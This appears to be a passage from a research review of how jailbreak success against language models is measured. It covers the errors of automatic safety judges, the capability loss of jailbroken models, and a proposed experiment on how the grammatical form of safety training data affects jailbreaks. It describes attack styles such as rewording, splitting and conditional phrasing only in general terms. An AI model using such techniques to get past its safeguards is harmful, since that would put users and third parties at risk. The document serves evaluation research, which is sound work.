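Automatic judges can create or hide an effect. The 150-model study used WildGuard, which classed 54.9% of a sample of replies as not refusing. Two of the study's authors, labelling the same replies without seeing its verdicts, put the share at 29.7%. WildGuard caught 97.7% of the replies that they counted as compliance (its recall), but only 52.8% of those it flagged were really compliance (its precision). The true rate follows from the reported one:

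$$\text{true rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}=0.549\times\frac{0.528}{0.977}\approx 0.297$$

Judging errors that are the same in every condition can make a difference look smaller or larger, but they rarely create one. Errors that depend on the form of the request are a bigger problem because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose models give harmful help on 20% of both commands and conditionals, and a judge catches all of it. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of the safe replies to commands and 20% of the safe replies to conditionals, the measured success rates will be 24% and 36%, and researchers would attribute to grammar a 12-point difference that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

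Judges' errors do vary in this way. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. One automatic judge had flagged every reply as harmful, but human raters found only 1,437 of them harmful. Other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced subset. On replies to direct harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for precision.

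These figures exaggerate how bad judges are in ordinary use, because the sample left out the many plain refusals that any judge would recognise. But the hard cases matter most when researchers compare attacks. Adding judges does not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

A judge can also miss real harm. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A dedicated classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, while three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. Comparing two studies that used different judges from this list would require human labels for both. In the factorial design, human raters should label a random sample of replies from every combination of training and test form, without knowing which combination each reply came from.

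Another fault is to count any reply that sounds willing as a successful attack. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked GPT-4o mini in 11 ways, removed replies with stock refusal phrases, and labelled the remaining 330 by whether they gave a complete, on-topic answer to the original harmful question. A judge from one jailbreak benchmark caught 98.63% of the complete answers, but its precision was only 23.61%. Those rates imply that it flagged 305 replies, of which 72 were complete answers. The other 233 often agreed to help without supplying what the question asked for.

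An attack that rewords or splits up a question can change its meaning, so that the model answers something less harmful. Phrasing a request as a conditional or a question might do the same. But a strict standard for success can overlook harmful answers. Huang and colleagues would count a partial answer to a dangerous question as a failed attack, even though it can still help someone.

Jailbroken models can also give worse answers than they normally do. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) measured this loss with multiple-choice science questions. Across 28 jailbreaks and five benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 20.4 percentage points, or 33.1% of its normal score. The more capable Claude Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.1 points, or 7.7%. Scores fell more on tasks that needed reasoning than on tasks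 that needed only recall. Developers therefore can't count on jailbreaks to make a strong model much less useful.

This creates a confound in the proposed experiment, because models with more instruction practice may give fuller answers whenever they comply. If researchers counted only complete harmful answers, the measured success rate would rise with practice even if the models refused just as often, and the result would seem to support the override view. They should record refusals separately from the usefulness of answers. They could measure usefulness as Zhu and colleagues did, by adding the same form instructions to harmless questions with known answers.

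### What researchers have already run

Researchers have run parts of this design separately.

| Part of the design | Closest experiment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data as commands, mixed or absent | Klerings and colleagues, on one base model | Safety data as questions, and different amounts of instruction practice |
| Safety data as questions, commands or mixed | Bianchi and colleagues | Rewording also changed what the requests asked for |
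| Replies with or without instructions | An and colleagues, on several base models | Removing the instructions also removed the harmful requests from the safety data |
| More instruction training with no new safety data | Cao and colleagues, on finished chat models | The datasets also differed in the style of their replies |
| Form instructions with controls | Wei and colleagues | The training data were secret |
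| Amplifying a command feature | Klerings and colleagues | No comparison of models with different safety data |
| Repeated pretraining | *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | The amount of instruction training and the form of the safety data stayed the same |

None of these experiments varied instruction practice and the form of the safety data independently, so the comparison most relevant to the override view is still missing. Klerings and colleagues came closest on the safety side. The drop they found for conditionals, from 85% to 8%, is too large to explain easily by the run-to-run variation in the 150-model study. The 23% success rate for commands after mixed training is less certain, because it comes from one training run in which about 23 of 100 requests succeeded.

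The full design would leave some confounds. Base models refuse some harmful requests, and may refuse some forms more than others. Comparing against the group without safety data would measure this tendency but not identify its source. Training on replies alone removes examples of how instructions are worded, so the two halves would differ in familiarity with instructions as well as in obedience. A closing line that presents an answer as complete may also make a request look suspicious, which would hide some of the pressure to obey.

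The design also covers only supervised fine-tuning. That is the right place to start, because Klerings and colleagues found that the sensitivity to form first appears there, but preference training and reinforcement learning could later strengthen or weaken it. Researchers could test this by continuing to train the same 60 models with those methods. Repeating the work at a larger scale would be much harder. In an earlier project cited in the 150-model study, one pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on A100 chips, so three runs would take about 45,000 hours before any safety training began.
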